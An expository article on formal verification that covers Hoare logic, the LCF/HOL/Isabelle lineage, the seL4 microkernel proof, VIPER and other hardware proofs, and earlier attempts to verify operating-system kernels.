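# Formal verification with Isabelle/HOL and the seL4 kernel

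## What it means to prove that software is correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property in every case that a mathematical model of the system allows. Engineers use it for software and hardware where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as processors, compilers, cryptographic code and operating systems. In its most demanding form, a person builds the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. Isabelle/HOL is a widely used proof assistant, and its best-known application is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code a research group in Sydney proved correct in 2009. "Correct" here means only that the code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. Somebody has to write that specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do.

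### Testing and proof

Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. In *seL4*, their 2010 article in Communications of the ACM, Klein, Andronick and colleagues use a one-line fragment of C to show how misleading that confidence can be:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

The three variables are of type int, which on most machines means whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Two tests can execute every line and take every branch, which testers call full coverage, and still miss two bugs. With x = 4 and y = 2, the condition is false, so the second branch computes 2/4, which C rounds to 0. With x = 8 and y = 16, the first branch computes 8/16, which also gives 0. But the first branch divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and the second does when x = 0 and y = −1.

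The article describes two faults, but there is a third. If x = −2,147,483,648 and y = −1, the quotient is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest int, so the division has undefined behavior under the C standard. Swapping the two values causes the same failure in the other branch.

Klein and colleagues concede that any competent tester would try zero. In a program longer than one line, though, it is hard to be sure that the tests have missed nothing. Even this fragment has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, of which 2^32 + 3 fail, so a random test has about one chance in four billion of exposing a bug. Trying every pair at a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made a similar calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds each, all 2^54 multiplications would have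 taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

To prove that the C fragment never divides by zero, one must show that the divisor is nonzero at each division, using only the facts that hold at that point. In the first branch, the only available fact is x < y, which does not imply that y is nonzero. The proof cannot get past this division, and examining why reveals failing inputs such as x = −1, y = 0, which nobody had to think of in advance. If the programmer adds the requirement that x and y are both positive, the proof succeeds in both branches and covers every pair of positive values.

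Klein and colleagues found 160 bugs in seL4 while proving that its C code matched its detailed design. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis also found 16 of these. Most of the 160 were typing errors, misreadings of the design or forgotten updates, though many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. This was not a controlled comparison, and a team that expects a proof may well test less, but a ten-to-one ratio is hard to explain by less testing alone.

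### Hoare triples

Most of the field writes this sort of reasoning in a notation that goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple has the form {P} c {Q}, where c is a piece of program and P and Q, the precondition and postcondition, are statements about its variables. It means that if P is true before c runs, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare originally put the braces around the program.) For the C fragment above, one true triple has the precondition "x and y are positive" and the postcondition "z is 0 or 1", because the fragment then divides the smaller number by the larger, or two equal numbers by each other.

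Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the numbers are non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

There is no precondition. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y, meaning that q and r are the quotient and remainder when x is divided by y. With x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

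| Passes through the loop | r | q | r + 5 × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The loop stops because 5 is greater than 2, and 17 divided by 5 is 3 with 2 left over. So far this is only a test. The idea for a proof is in the last column. The equation x = r + y × q is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every pass through the loop preserves it.

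The invariant, x = r + y × q, holds at the start because r is x and q is 0. To show that a pass preserves it, Hoare works backwards with a rule for assignments, which says that whatever should be true of a variable after an assignment must be true of the assigned expression before it. The pass ends with q := 1 + q, and x = r + y × q should hold after that, so x = r + y × (1 + q) must hold before it. The preceding step is r := r − y, so x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) must hold before that. Multiplying out cancels the subtracted y against the added one and leaves x = r + y × q, the invariant itself, which was true when the pass began. The subtraction is safe because the loop only runs while y ≤ r. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y at the end. The argument doesn't depend on the values 17 and 5, so it covers every x and y.

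The triple concerns only runs that finish. If y = 0, each pass subtracts nothing from r, so the program runs forever and the triple is still true. Hoare points out this limitation himself. Ruling out endless runs takes a separate proof of termination, which the seL4 team supplied for every call that a program can make to the kernel.

### Model, specification and proof

Any verification involves a model of the program and its surroundings, a specification, and a proof that the model meets the specification. A machine should check the proof. Any one of the three can be wrong even when the other two are right.

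Binary search is the standard example of a wrong model. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, and tested it as well. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for two decades, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same bug. When Bentley wrote, nobody expected lists long enough to trigger the fault, which is in the line that computes the middle as (low + high) / 2. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, wraps round to −1,194,967,296, and gives a "middle" position of about minus 600 million.

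Bloch concluded from this that a program must be tested as well as proved correct. That is sound advice, but Bentley's tests also missed the bug. Bentley's reasoning was valid for the unlimited integers of mathematics, but the program ran on a computer's limited ones. Hoare had warned about this difference in 1969 and listed three ways a machine might treat a number that grows too large. The bug is easy to find with the right model. Erkok's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* describes the same line using 32-bit integers, and an automatic solver reports the overflow.

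*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines faults in specifications and checking in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so one of the systems, IronFleet, contained code to discard duplicates and make each request take effect exactly once. Its specification did not require this, and when the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. A proof cannot settle this kind of disagreement because it is about what people wanted from the system.

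In the same system, a tool that ran the verifier on each file misread the output whenever the underlying solver crashed, and then reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The error was in this tool and not in the part that does the reasoning. Isabelle limits the damage from such errors by letting only a small logical kernel create theorems.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The other 11 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, where the model didn't match reality. One server's developers, for example, had assumed that a single read from the network always returns a whole message. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is a good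 reason to look for bugs first in the specifications, the tools and the code that connects a verified program to the outside world.

The proof method also affects what can be established. In interactive proof, a person supplies the ideas and the proof assistant checks them, which is slow but doesn't limit the kind of property or the number of possible states. Model checking automatically explores every state that a model can reach, so it suits models with few enough states to explore. Static analysis examines program text without running it, usually to rule out particular classes of error, such as the use of an invalid memory address. Automatic solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be true, and they work best when someone has split the problem into small pieces. The seL4 team relied mainly on interactive proof because it wanted to establish everything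 the kernel does, not just the absence of certain errors.

### Kernels, microkernels and capabilities

A modern processor has at least two modes. In kernel mode, software can access all memory and every device, while in user mode it can access only what the operating system permits. The operating-system kernel is the software that runs in kernel mode, and ordinary applications have to go through it to open a file or send a message.

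Every other protection on the machine, including passwords, file permissions, the secrecy of encryption keys in memory and the separation between a web browser and a banking application, depends on the kernel restricting what each program can access. An attacker who finds a flaw that lets them run their own code in kernel mode can read the keys and change the permissions without facing any further barrier.

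Mainstream kernels are very large. Linux has around 20 million lines of source code, according to *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025). By the rule of thumb cited in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), one to three bugs per thousand lines, it would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, any of which an attacker might exploit. A microkernel is meant to reduce this risk by keeping only the most basic functions in kernel mode, such as separating programs' memory, switching between programs and carrying calls from one to another. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs in user mode, so a break-in through a network driver does not give the attacker control of the whole machine.

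Heiser, one of seL4's creators, and his group studied known Linux compromises of the most severe class. He reports that a microkernel design would have eliminated an estimated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to a lower class. A microkernel's small size also makes it easier to verify. A well-designed one has about 10,000 lines, and Heiser notes that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. But such a kernel does very little, so developers have to build services such as files and networking on top of it.

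Programs that share nothing would be of little use, so the kernel also needs a way to grant access. seL4 does this with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that the kernel holds for a program, and it names one object and the program's rights over it. Heiser gives the example of Alice, who wants to process one file with an untrusted program from the internet. On Linux, the program ordinarily runs with Alice's rights and can open anything she can. In a capability system, Alice gives it one capability to read the input file and another to write the output, and the kernel rejects every other request. A program's capabilities are therefore a complete record of what it may access, which helps in proving security properties.

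### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, a member of the L4 family of microkernels that began in the mid-1990s. On 29 July 2009 its developers finished a proof in Isabelle/HOL of functional correctness: everything the C code can do is something the specification allows, a relation known as refinement. It follows that the verified code has no buffer overflows, no invalid pointers and no calls that never return, provided that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work as Klein and colleagues assumed. They were careful to add that this did not make seL4 secure for every purpose, since "secure" would first need a definition. Later proofs took up that problem for integrity, confidentiality and availability, and extended the guarantee from the C code to the machine code on some processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*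 page counts no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years. This is the project's own tally, but the same page also admits to small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proofs leave out. Some of these are recent. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the July 2026 version repaired a fault in the handling of the processor's cache that could crash the kernel on older 32-bit Arm chips.

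## From LCF to Isabelle/HOL, and the first proofs about hardware, 1972 to 2003

Isabelle's design goes back to a shortage of computer memory. In 1972 Robin Milner, at Stanford University, wrote a program for checking proofs in Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions, or LCF. A user stated a goal and split it into smaller goals with a fixed set of commands until the program could prove each one. The program stored every proof in full, so memory limited the size of a proof, and users could not easily add their own commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both problems in a successor, Edinburgh LCF.

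### Theorems as an abstract type

Milner solved the memory problem by discarding each proof and keeping only the final statement. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares the new system to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones. The system then needed a way to stop a faulty program from recording an unproved statement.

In Edinburgh LCF that protection comes from the programming language, ML, which Milner's group designed for the purpose. ML's type checker rejects a program that supplies, say, a number where a list should go. A programmer can also declare an abstract type, whose values other code can create only through a fixed list of functions. Milner declared an abstract type called thm, for theorem, and made the inference rules of the logic its functions. A cut-down version might look like this:

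```
assume : formula -> thm        from A, make  A ⊢ A
conj   : thm * thm -> thm      from ⊢ A and ⊢ B, make  ⊢ A ∧ B
mp     : thm * thm -> thm      from ⊢ A ⟶ B and ⊢ A, make  ⊢ B
```

The statement to the right of ⊢ is a theorem under the assumptions to its left. Suppose a programmer wants a theorem that 0 = 1. No function turns an arbitrary formula into a theorem. The closest is assume, which gives only "0 = 1 ⊢ 0 = 1", meaning that 0 = 1 follows from itself. A longer program can't produce the theorem either, because every value of type thm comes from one of these functions, applied to theorems made earlier in the same way. Running the program therefore carries out a proof, even though the proof isn't stored. The 1979 book on the system, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012), says that "all values of type thm must be theorems", whatever procedures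 the user defines. The code for this type is called the logical kernel.

A mistake in code outside the logical kernel can waste a user's time, but it can't produce a false theorem. Most of this code consists of tactics, which work backwards from a goal. A tactic returns a list of smaller goals and a function that is meant to turn theorems for those goals into a theorem for the original one. For the goal A ∧ B, a correct tactic returns the goals A and B and a function that calls conj. If the programmer forgets B, the user proves only A. The function then has one theorem, but conj needs two, so the program stops with an error. This design makes proof procedures harder to write, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) acknowledge in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, but it leaves people with much less code to trust.

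Users still have to trust the logical kernel. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) likens it to an operating-system kernel, which alone has the right to perform unsafe operations, and points out that a sceptic gets no certificate to check independently. Gordon also worried that if the code that reads formulas swapped "true" and "false", and the code that prints them swapped the two back, a user could see a different statement from the one actually proved. Researchers have since found soundness bugs in Isabelle itself, though rarely.

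### Higher-order logic

Scott's logic suited the theory of programming languages but was needlessly complicated for most other uses. Mike Gordon, who had joined Milner's project in 1975, wanted to prove facts about circuits. At Cambridge in the 1980s, he kept the LCF machinery but replaced its logic with higher-order logic, close to the version Alonzo Church published in 1940. He launched the resulting system, HOL, in 1986.

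In higher-order logic every expression, or term, has a type. There is a type bool of truth values and a type with infinitely many members, and for any types σ and τ there is a type σ ⇒ τ of functions from σ to τ. A term is a variable, a constant, a function applied to an argument, or a function written with a lambda, such as λx. x + 1 for the function that adds one. No other kinds of term are needed, even for quantifiers and sets. "For all x, P x" is the constant ∀ applied to the function λx. P x, and a set of numbers is a function from numbers to bool that returns true for exactly the members of the set.

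The logic is "higher-order" because variables can stand for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. Mathematical induction, for example, becomes a single statement about every property P of the natural numbers:

```
∀P. P 0 ∧ (∀n. P n ⟶ P (n + 1)) ⟶ (∀n. P n)
```

First-order logic, where variables stand only for individual objects, needs a separate axiom for each predicate P. Higher-order logic lets variables stand for predicates too, and its types keep this freedom from causing contradictions. For example, Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves would require a term x x, in which x is applied to itself. Then x would need both some type σ and the type σ ⇒ bool, which is impossible because no type equals a longer type that contains it.

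The logic needs very few axioms. HOL Light, John Harrison's compact version, has three: functions that agree on every argument are equal, an operator picks out an object with a given property whenever one exists, and one of the types is infinite.

Users of HOL then define numbers, lists, programs and processors without adding more axioms, because a careless axiom can make the logic inconsistent. For example, a user who assumes that some function satisfies f n = f n + 1 can subtract f n from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. HOL's basic form of definition is c = t, where c is a new name and t uses only what already exists. Users can also define a new type as a non-empty subset of an existing one.

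A recursive definition doesn't have this form, because the new name occurs on both sides. HOL instead uses a theorem, proved once, that for any starting value and any step there is a function on the natural numbers that begins with that value and follows that step. A tool uses the theorem to define the function the user wants, then derives the recursive equations. It rejects the equation f n = f n + 1, which doesn't fit the pattern. Inductive sets work similarly. To define the even numbers as those reachable from 0 by repeatedly adding 2, one takes the intersection of all sets that contain 0 and contain n + 2 whenever they contain n. Tom Melham wrote a tool that automates the definition of recursive datatypes such as lists and trees. Gordon thought Melham's tool did more than anything else to turn HOL from a hardware tool into a general one.

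Even with this approach, early versions of HOL allowed contradictions, because they accepted definitions in which t depended on a type that c did not mention. For example, one could define c as "any two members of type α are equal", with α left open. This statement is true if α has one member and false if α is bool, so c would be both true and false. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones each noticed the problem, and an extra condition on definitions fixed it. Andrew Pitts then proved by hand that the corrected rules could not introduce a contradiction.

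### Isabelle

Lawrence Paulson, who had rebuilt much of LCF at Cambridge, began Isabelle in the mid-1980s for a different logic, Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory. In *How Isabelle emerged from the trends of the 1980s*, Paulson (2022) recalls looking at a rival program in Gothenburg and feeling sure that he could do better. He wanted to handle a formula that would fill a couple of screens.

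In LCF and HOL, each inference rule is a piece of ML code, whereas Isabelle treats most rules as data. For example, the rule for inferring "φ(a)" from "∀x. φ(x)" is a template, which Isabelle applies by unification, filling in blanks so that two expressions match. Matching the template's premise against a known theorem gives a step forward, and matching its conclusion against a goal gives a step backward. The logical kernel only has to implement a small logic for combining templates, so users can define other logics on top of it. Gordon noted that building in unification makes Isabelle's trusted core considerably more complex than HOL's.

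By 1991 more than 80 projects were using HOL, but Isabelle could not yet handle higher-order logic. Its templates could not refer to types. Tobias Nipkow solved this by grouping types into classes, and the first version of Isabelle/HOL appeared that year. It has been by far the most important use of Isabelle since, and the freedom to choose another logic has mattered less than Paulson might have expected.

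### Reversing a list twice

A standard exercise for beginners in Isabelle is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. It starts with three definitions:

```
datatype 'a list = Nil ("[]") | Cons 'a "'a list" (infixr "#" 65)

fun app (infixr "@" 65) where
  "[] @ ys = ys"
| "(x # xs) @ ys = x # (xs @ ys)"

fun rev where
  "rev [] = []"
| "rev (x # xs) = rev xs @ [x]"
```

A list is either empty or an element x in front of a shorter list xs, written x # xs. The sign @ joins two lists, and [x] is short for x # []. The user states the goal, rev (rev xs) = xs, and asks for induction on xs. Isabelle replies with two goals:

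```
1. rev (rev []) = []
2. ⋀a xs. rev (rev xs) = xs ⟹ rev (rev (a # xs)) = a # xs
```

The prefix "⋀a xs." means that a and xs are arbitrary, and what comes before ⟹ may be assumed. The user now calls the simplifier, which replaces the left-hand side of a known equation with its right-hand side wherever it can. Two uses of rev [] = [] settle goal 1. In goal 2 the definition of rev applies once, and then the simplifier has nothing left to use:

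```
1. ⋀a xs. rev (rev xs) = xs ⟹ rev (rev xs @ [a]) = a # xs
```

The proof needs a fact about reversing two joined lists. A tempting guess is rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys, but when the user types it in, a tool called Quickcheck automatically tries small examples and reports that it fails for xs = [a₁] and ys = [a₂]. The two parts have to change places. So the user states rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs instead, and again applies induction on xs and the simplifier. Two goals remain:

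```
1. rev ys = rev ys @ []
2. ⋀a xs. rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs ⟹
     (rev ys @ rev xs) @ [a] = rev ys @ (rev xs @ [a])
```

These call for two simpler facts, that joining an empty list on the right changes nothing and that brackets don't matter when joining three lists. Induction and the simplifier prove both without further help. For xs @ [] = xs, the only interesting case is (a # xs) @ [] = a # xs. The definition of @ turns the left side into a # (xs @ []), and the induction assumption turns that into a # xs. The finished proof puts the simple facts first:

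```
lemma app_Nil [simp]: "xs @ [] = xs"
  by (induct xs) simp_all
lemma app_assoc [simp]: "(xs @ ys) @ zs = xs @ (ys @ zs)"
  by (induct xs) simp_all
lemma rev_app [simp]: "rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs"
  by (induct xs) simp_all
theorem rev_rev: "rev (rev xs) = xs"
  by (induct xs) simp_all
```

The label [simp] adds each fact to the rules the simplifier uses. In the last proof, the simplifier can now prove the goal that was stuck. It rewrites rev (rev xs @ [a]) to [a] @ rev (rev xs), then to [a] @ xs, then to a # xs.

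The simplifier handles equations. A companion tool, the classical reasoner, handles "and", "or", quantifiers and sets, and the command auto combines the two. Sledgehammer, which Paulson and his group added in the 2000s, helps when the user suspects that the library already contains the necessary facts but doesn't know which ones they are. It picks promising facts from the thousands available, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and passes them to outside programs that search for proofs. When one succeeds, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of facts that program used, typically no more than eight, and Isabelle finds a proof from those facts through its own logical kernel, so nobody has to trust the outside program. Sledgehammer could have found the fact about joined lists if someone had already proved it, but it would not have produced that fact or chosen the induction, which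 took most of the thought.

The four short proofs record commands and leave out what each command achieved. For long proofs this becomes unbearable, and Paulson and colleagues compare reading them to "playing blindfold chess". In the late 1990s Makarius Wenzel gave Isabelle a second language, Isar, in which the author writes out the intermediate statements:

```
theorem rev_rev: "rev (rev xs) = xs"
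proof (induct xs)
  case Nil
  show ?case by simp
next
  case (Cons a xs)
  have "rev (rev (a # xs)) = a # rev (rev xs)" by simp
  also have "... = a # xs" using Cons by simp
  finally show ?case .
qed
```

A mathematician could follow this with little training, and when a later change breaks the proof, the failing line shows where.

### Circuits as relations

Gordon's method for hardware is simple enough to show in full. A signal is a function from time to values, and a device is a relation between its input and output signals. An inverter, which turns true into false and false into true, is Inv(a, b) = (∀t. b t = ¬ a t). To connect two inverters in series, one joins their descriptions with "and", and hides the wire between them with "there exists":

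```
Two(a, c) = (∃b. Inv(a, b) ∧ Inv(b, c))
```

Two(a, c) implies that c t = ¬¬ a t = a t at every time t, so the pair passes its input through unchanged. The wire b is a function, so "there exists b" needs higher-order logic. A processor can be described in the same way, with many more parts.

Such a model can be inconsistent. If a designer connects one wire to both power and ground, the model says that the wire is always true and always false. A contradiction implies anything, so one could "prove" that this short circuit meets any specification. In *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, Paulson (2023) accepts that Gordon's models cover only logical function and that designers need other tools for the rest. Glynn Winskel proposed a more realistic model that included signal strength, but it did not catch on.

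In 1983, Gordon used a forerunner of HOL to verify a toy computer of his own. The verification took several hours of processing on a machine with two megabytes of memory. Jeff Joyce later verified the computer again in HOL and had a chip made from the design. The next attempt was on a processor intended for sale.

### VIPER and the word "proved"

In the mid-1980s, three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER, a 32-bit processor for use in systems such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple so that a proof would be possible, with few instructions and no interrupts. It stopped when it detected an error. They described it at four levels, from the instruction set down to the logic gates, and planned to prove that each level matched the one above. The laboratory hired Avra Cohn at Cambridge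 to do the upper part of the proof in HOL.

John Cullyer, who led the team, had already proved by hand that the second level, the "major-state machine", agreed with the instruction set. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, this took him three weeks, and Cohn's machine-checked version took six person-months and over a million inferences. The extra work revealed mistakes, one of which Brock and Hunt (1991) describe in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*. The major-state machine checked for illegal instructions in the previous contents of the instruction register instead of checking the instruction it had just fetched, so Cullyer's proof was wrong. The chips were unaffected because the manufacturers had worked from other documents, but for the same reason a proof about the major-state machine was little evidence about the chips.

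By 1989 the chain of proof looked like this:

| Levels | Work done | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and major-state machine | Complete proof in HOL | Any analysis of the arithmetic, which both levels treat as the same sealed box |
| Instruction set and block model | Over seven million inferences in HOL | The final comparison between the two levels |
| Block model and logic gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a formal check of the complete arithmetic unit |

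Brock and Hunt also noticed that nothing in the formal work showed that VIPER's addition operation correctly added numbers. The specification described what happened to the bits, but no theorem related those bits to whole numbers.

Companies were meanwhile advertising VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Cohn objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that one can prove things only about descriptions of a chip and its designer's intentions, and that these descriptions may be wrong. As an example, she described how she had swapped the names of two lines while translating VIPER's block diagram into logic, then derived plausible results from the faulty version. She later found the mistake by looking through the text, without help from the proof.

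VIPER's first commercial user, Teknis International Railroad Systems, threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a July 1990 Computer Weekly article that Randell (1990) reposted in *Viper and its Formal Verification*. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed VIPER technology, took the Ministry to the High Court, but the firm went into liquidation before a judge ruled. That May, a defence minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 May 1991 vol 191 cc610-1W* (1991). He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that the Ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system.

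The VIPER dispute was partly about what "proof" means, but that disagreement was less fundamental than MacKenzie (1991) took it to be in *The fangs of the VIPER*. Cohn had said plainly which steps she had not finished, and no common definition of proof allows for leaving out the last step. When Cullyer read a draft of Brock and Hunt's criticisms, he wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin.

### The objections of 1979 and 1988

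Critics had been predicting failure for a decade. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians need more than a proof to believe a theorem. They come to believe it as colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use it in other work, finding mistakes along the way. The three critics thought nobody would do this with a proof about a large program, because it would be long and dull. They also objected that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are nearly as complicated as the programs. They imagined a programmer who submits 20,000 lines to an automatic verifier, then repeatedly corrects and resubmits them, and gets "NOT VERIFIED" every time because nothing that large made by people is perfect.

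Some practitioners were delighted. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the authors in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he need not look out for formal proofs of programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs about concurrent programs, also replied. In a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he granted that the article made excellent observations. He objected that it offered a choice between engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it, though he admitted that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

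Edinburgh LCF offers a better answer to the point about readers. Nobody needs to read Cohn's million inferences if a small logical kernel has checked each one. People need to read only the kernel, which serves every proof, and the statement of the theorem. The authors' argument about specifications was stronger, since the mistakes in VIPER's descriptions were of the kind that attentive readers catch. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, still held that a proof is more than a check, and pointed to the over two hundred published proofs of one theorem of Gauss's. That is true of mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem holds, but the buyer of a processor mostly wants to know that it works correctly in every case.

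The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988, in an article reprinted as Fetzer (2001), *Program Verification*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical object, so one can prove things about it, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical process behaves. He concluded that a complete guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. A group of computer scientists replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the magazine that had published the article. They said that nobody in the field was aiming for an absolute guarantee, and criticised the editors for printing the article. McCarthy (1989) began his reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, with the field's history, which goes back to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann in the 1940s.

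Fetzer was right about the logic, and VIPER's advertisements show that the point needed making. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, John Kershaw, by then VIPER's project leader, cited Fetzer and conceded that one can't strictly claim a proof of any physical device. But the same argument applies to an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge, and engineers still make these calculations even though steel can rust. Fetzer later told critics in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. A philosophical argument can't settle the practical question of how many failures a proof prevents.

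### Division at Intel, and the ARM6

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, while the correct answer is about 1.33382. The Pentium worked out each digit of a quotient by looking up the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table, and five cells that should have held the digit 2 held 0. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, and testing had missed the error because it was so rare. Replacing the chips cost the company 475 million dollars, and after that proofs about arithmetic were no longer seen as only of academic interest.

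John Harrison, a former student of Gordon's who had built a theory of the real numbers in HOL, joined Intel in 1998. His work there included division on the company's Itanium processor, which had no single instruction for dividing floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. To divide by b, software started from an estimate y of 1/b, accurate to almost nine bits, and improved it in rounds. If e = 1 − b × y is the error, the new estimate is y + e × y, and its error is 1 − b × (y + e × y) = e − e × (1 − e) = e². Each round therefore doubles the number of correct bits, from about 9 to 18, 36 and then 71, which is more than the 53 bits that the usual double-precision format holds.

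That argument takes a few lines on paper, but it assumes exact arithmetic. The processor rounds at every step, and the international standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the final answer to equal the true quotient after rounding. When the true quotient lies almost halfway between two representable numbers, a tiny error can produce the wrong one. Harrison used HOL Light to prove that the rounded result was correct for every pair of inputs in range, far more pairs than anyone could test. The proofs assumed that the processor's basic multiply-and-add operation was correct, so they covered the division algorithm but not the circuits.

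In 2003, Anthony Fox at Cambridge published a HOL proof about a whole processor, the ARM6. It was a commercial design from the early 1990s, and its designers, unlike VIPER's, did not have a proof in mind. The ARM6 fetches one instruction while it decodes a second and executes a third, so at most moments its registers don't correspond to any point in the program as a programmer would understand it. Fox's proof picks out the clock cycles at which an instruction finishes and shows that the visible registers and memory then hold what the instruction set requires. Cohn had left this kind of comparison unfinished for VIPER. Fox's proof did not extend down to logic gates. His mathematical description of the ARM instruction set later became a foundation for proofs about compiled programs, including seL4.

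## Earlier kernel proofs and the design of seL4, 1978 to 2007

Researchers were trying to prove operating-system kernels correct before Gordon built HOL. For about thirty years, they either finished proofs about kernels too small to be useful or designed useful systems and stopped long before finishing the proofs.

### UCLA Secure Unix, PSOS and Kit

In the 1970s a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote UCLA Secure Unix for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Its kernel provided much the same services as a modern microkernel. The group described the kernel at four levels of detail, from a model of access rights down to the Pascal code, and meant to prove that each level matched the one above. By 1980, after four or five person-years, they had written about 90% of the specifications and completed about 20% of the code proofs.

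These figures come from Klein's survey *Operating System Verification*, which he wrote while working on the still unfinished seL4 proof. He reports that the UCLA group valued the specifications, because writing them exposed serious security errors, but found the code proofs painful and advised waiting for better tools. Invariants were a large part of the proofs. The kernel's data structures depended on each other more than the group had expected, and Klein suspects that this is normal in a microkernel, since designers take out of the kernel anything that can be separated from the rest.

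UCLA Secure Unix was also slow, in some cases ten times slower than ordinary Unix. The seL4 team's 2009 conference paper, *seL4*, attributes this to simplifications made for verification. According to Klein's survey, the UCLA group instead blamed a non-optimising compiler and the time spent switching between programs.

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was a larger project that ran from 1973 to 1983. It covered a whole operating system in 17 layers, with new hardware for the lowest six. The hardware used an extra bit to mark each memory word that held a capability, and no instruction could forge a capability. The designers wrote formal descriptions of layers as high as secure e-mail, but they carried out only a few simple proofs as illustrations.

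William Bevier finished a proof in 1987 by choosing a much smaller kernel. Kit, short for "kernel for isolated tasks", had about 300 machine instructions for an invented but realistic processor. It let a fixed number of tasks take turns on the processor, send each other one-word messages and use devices. Bevier's machine-checked proof showed that the tasks behaved as if they were all running at once and could affect each other only through messages. Kit was of little practical use because it could not create new tasks or provide virtual memory, but it showed that low-level detail was not in itself an obstacle to verification.

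### VFiasco and Verisoft

The next serious attempt came more than a decade later. In 2001, researchers in Dresden and Nijmegen began VFiasco, a project to verify Fiasco, an existing L4 microkernel written in C++. They first had to give C++ a precise mathematical meaning, and did so for a large part of the language. But an interrupt could stop almost any part of Fiasco midway, and because the kernel itself manages virtual memory, even reading from memory could fail. Neither VFiasco nor its successor, Robin, verified a substantial part of a kernel.

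In *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel*, Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues argue that working backwards from finished code is hard because low-level code doesn't make clear what its programmers intended, and some of its behaviour comes from bugs.

The German project Verisoft, which began in 2003 with 14.8 million euros of government money, took the opposite approach and built everything for verification. It had its own processor, a simplified C-like language called C0, a compiler, a kernel and an e-mail program, and it aimed to prove a single theorem covering everything from the logic gates to the e-mail program. About three quarters of the proofs were in Isabelle/HOL when Klein wrote his survey. But hardly anyone used the processor, and Verisoft's scientific director considered it acceptable for the software to run 100 times slower if that made verification easier.

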